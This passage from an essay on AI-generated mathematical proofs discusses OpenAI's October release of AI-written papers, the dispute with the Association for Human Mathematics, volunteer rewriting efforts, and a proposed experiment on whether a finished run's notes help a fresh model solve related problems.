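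There is already some evidence that AI results help with later problems. After the unit distance disproof, four mathematicians used related techniques on Erdős's sum-product conjecture. OpenAI's agents had the Euler solution in their prompts when they solved Navier–Stokes. But people hear about the results that proved useful, and nobody has counted the AI results that led nowhere.

Asking good questions may be harder for models than answering them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at it, and that their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. In the same interview he said AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. OpenAI's 199-page zeta paper appeared less than three months later, so his view of machines' questions could also soon be out of date.

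### Insights that end with the run

A model might understand something during a run, but no one benefits if the idea never reaches a file or the final answer. The unpublished private reasoning from Anthropic's August zeta run may have contained such ideas.

People lose ideas too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says he never wrote down his best theorem. The proof came to him as he prepared his last invited conference talk, and he only had time to add an informal remark to the final slide. He had already left academia to start a company and was too busy to publish a clean proof.

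But Bessis still had the idea afterwards and could have explained it to a colleague. Thurston thought much of mathematics survives this way. Within a speciality, one person can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and pictures. The same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper. A group can keep a way of thinking alive for years even though its papers record something more formal.

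A finished run leaves only the paper, its notes and perhaps an edited record of its reasoning. People cannot ask the same agent what it had in mind. They can give the paper to a new agent, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games proof, but the new agent has to work out the explanation from the text. The quality of the writing therefore matters much more than it would for a human author who can answer questions.

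### The October papers and the effort to rewrite them

Much of the anger at OpenAI's October release was about its writing. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. They should also give a better explanation of any idea they use that earlier papers explained badly. She complains that OpenAI did not credit ideas properly and spread 372 results over 719 files, problems that would lead a journal to send a paper back for revision.

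The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also said mathematicians had not asked for the work.

Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, "even a hated corporation". He thought the association had given no reason why leaving them unsolved would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also thought nobody could enforce such a rule once anyone with a subscription could use similar models. He supports pressing AI companies to behave better and wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

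The two sides disagree about what OpenAI's advisers wanted. Aaronson wrote that the company released the results on the recommendation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The association says the group had told AI companies in its first statement not to test advanced problems on internal models at all. Both accounts could be true if the group opposed such tests but preferred publication to secrecy once OpenAI had the results.

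Aaronson has the better argument about whether people may use AI on open problems. But the association's doubts about progress are reasonable if progress means human understanding, since hardly anyone understood the proofs when OpenAI released them.

On 24 October, the mathematicians Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced in *oai-math-revised* a public collection of revised versions of the papers, because the originals could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They invited everyone, including students, professors and amateurs, to contribute, and asked for volunteers to review papers in each subject.

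Tao (2026) encouraged similar work in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, which invited readers to use AI to enhance human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it. The challenge concerns Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros that would make the primes much harder to predict. The day before, Tao had posted a sketch of a proof that they do not exist. Readers would explore its arguments by applying them to an older, related problem. In November, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He put a human-readable proof about the Euler equations first and the generalised Riemann hypothesis last.

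Rewriting takes time, and universities mostly reward new theorems. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving similar academic credit for what he calls a motivated explanation. Avigad describes a related idea from the philosopher Rebecca Morris, who considers a proof motivated if readers can see how someone might have anticipated each step. An October paper could be entirely correct without being motivated in this sense.

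Such work would matter even if AI could prove everything. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (2026), Daniel Litt imagines a library of every proof, written by superintelligent AIs. Nothing would be left to search for in the usual sense, but people would still have to decide which books to open and make sense of them. Litt is optimistic about his own future in mathematics and expects to do his best work with AI tools.

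When proofs were hard to find, solving a famous problem more or less guaranteed that the work mattered. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks this is no longer true now that proofs are easy to produce, so mathematicians have to argue openly about which questions are worth their time. AI can help them explore the options, but in his view it cannot decide what matters to people.

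In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people often say it has solved chess. The comparison is limited because chess has fixed rules and a fixed way to win, whereas mathematicians keep choosing new questions, and a good explanation of one result often suggests the next.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test part of this by giving a fresh model the notes from a finished run and measuring whether the notes help it solve related problems. If the run produced usable understanding, the notes should help with problems that need the same insight in a different setting.

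Several real runs have come close to this test. Anthropic's second zeta session had notes from the first, and GPT-5.2 Pro had the gluon paper when it extended the result to gravity, but nobody reported how either would have done without that earlier work.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September but could do it in 30 hours by November. Lessons from the first attempt may have helped, but Anthropic was also using a newer model, so the cause of the speedup is unclear.

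In a controlled experiment on easier questions, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Dynamic Cheatsheet*, 2025) let models keep notes from one question to the next while their weights stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on AIME contest problems more than doubled. On a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99%.

The second result shows why the choice of problems matters. GPT-4o discovered that it could solve the puzzle with a short program, which it saved for reuse. The improvement was real, but it came from a better way to search that would be useless on most other problems. Test problems for a long run would have to differ enough that copying a method could not solve them.

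A fuller experiment could start from one long run and give the same model the same budget under four conditions.

| What the model receives | What a better score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | This is the baseline |
| The finished proof | The result itself helps with related problems |
| The proof and all the notes, including failed attempts | The run learned things that the proof leaves out |
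| A version of the proof rewritten by experts | Human explanation adds something the model can use |

A fifth group could receive equally long notes from an unrelated run, in case extra text helps or distracts the model whatever it contains.

The experiment would be affordable for an AI company. If the model solved 10% of the problems with no help and the researchers wanted a good chance of detecting a rise to 20%, each group would need about 200 runs. At Leech and colleagues' rough price of $100 to $1,000 for a three-hour run, the four main groups would together cost between $80,000 and $800,000, compared with the millions of dollars OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

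The harder part would be finding 200 suitable problems. They would have to be related to the original but not so closely that the answer was obvious, and experts would have to choose them before seeing any results. The researchers would also need to keep later papers out of the model's training data.

Even a large effect would show only that models could use the notes, which would satisfy Avigad's definition but not Thurston's. To test human understanding, researchers could give graduate students either an original OpenAI paper or its revised version and compare how well they solve related problems. The volunteers rewriting the October papers are already producing the pairs of texts for such a test.
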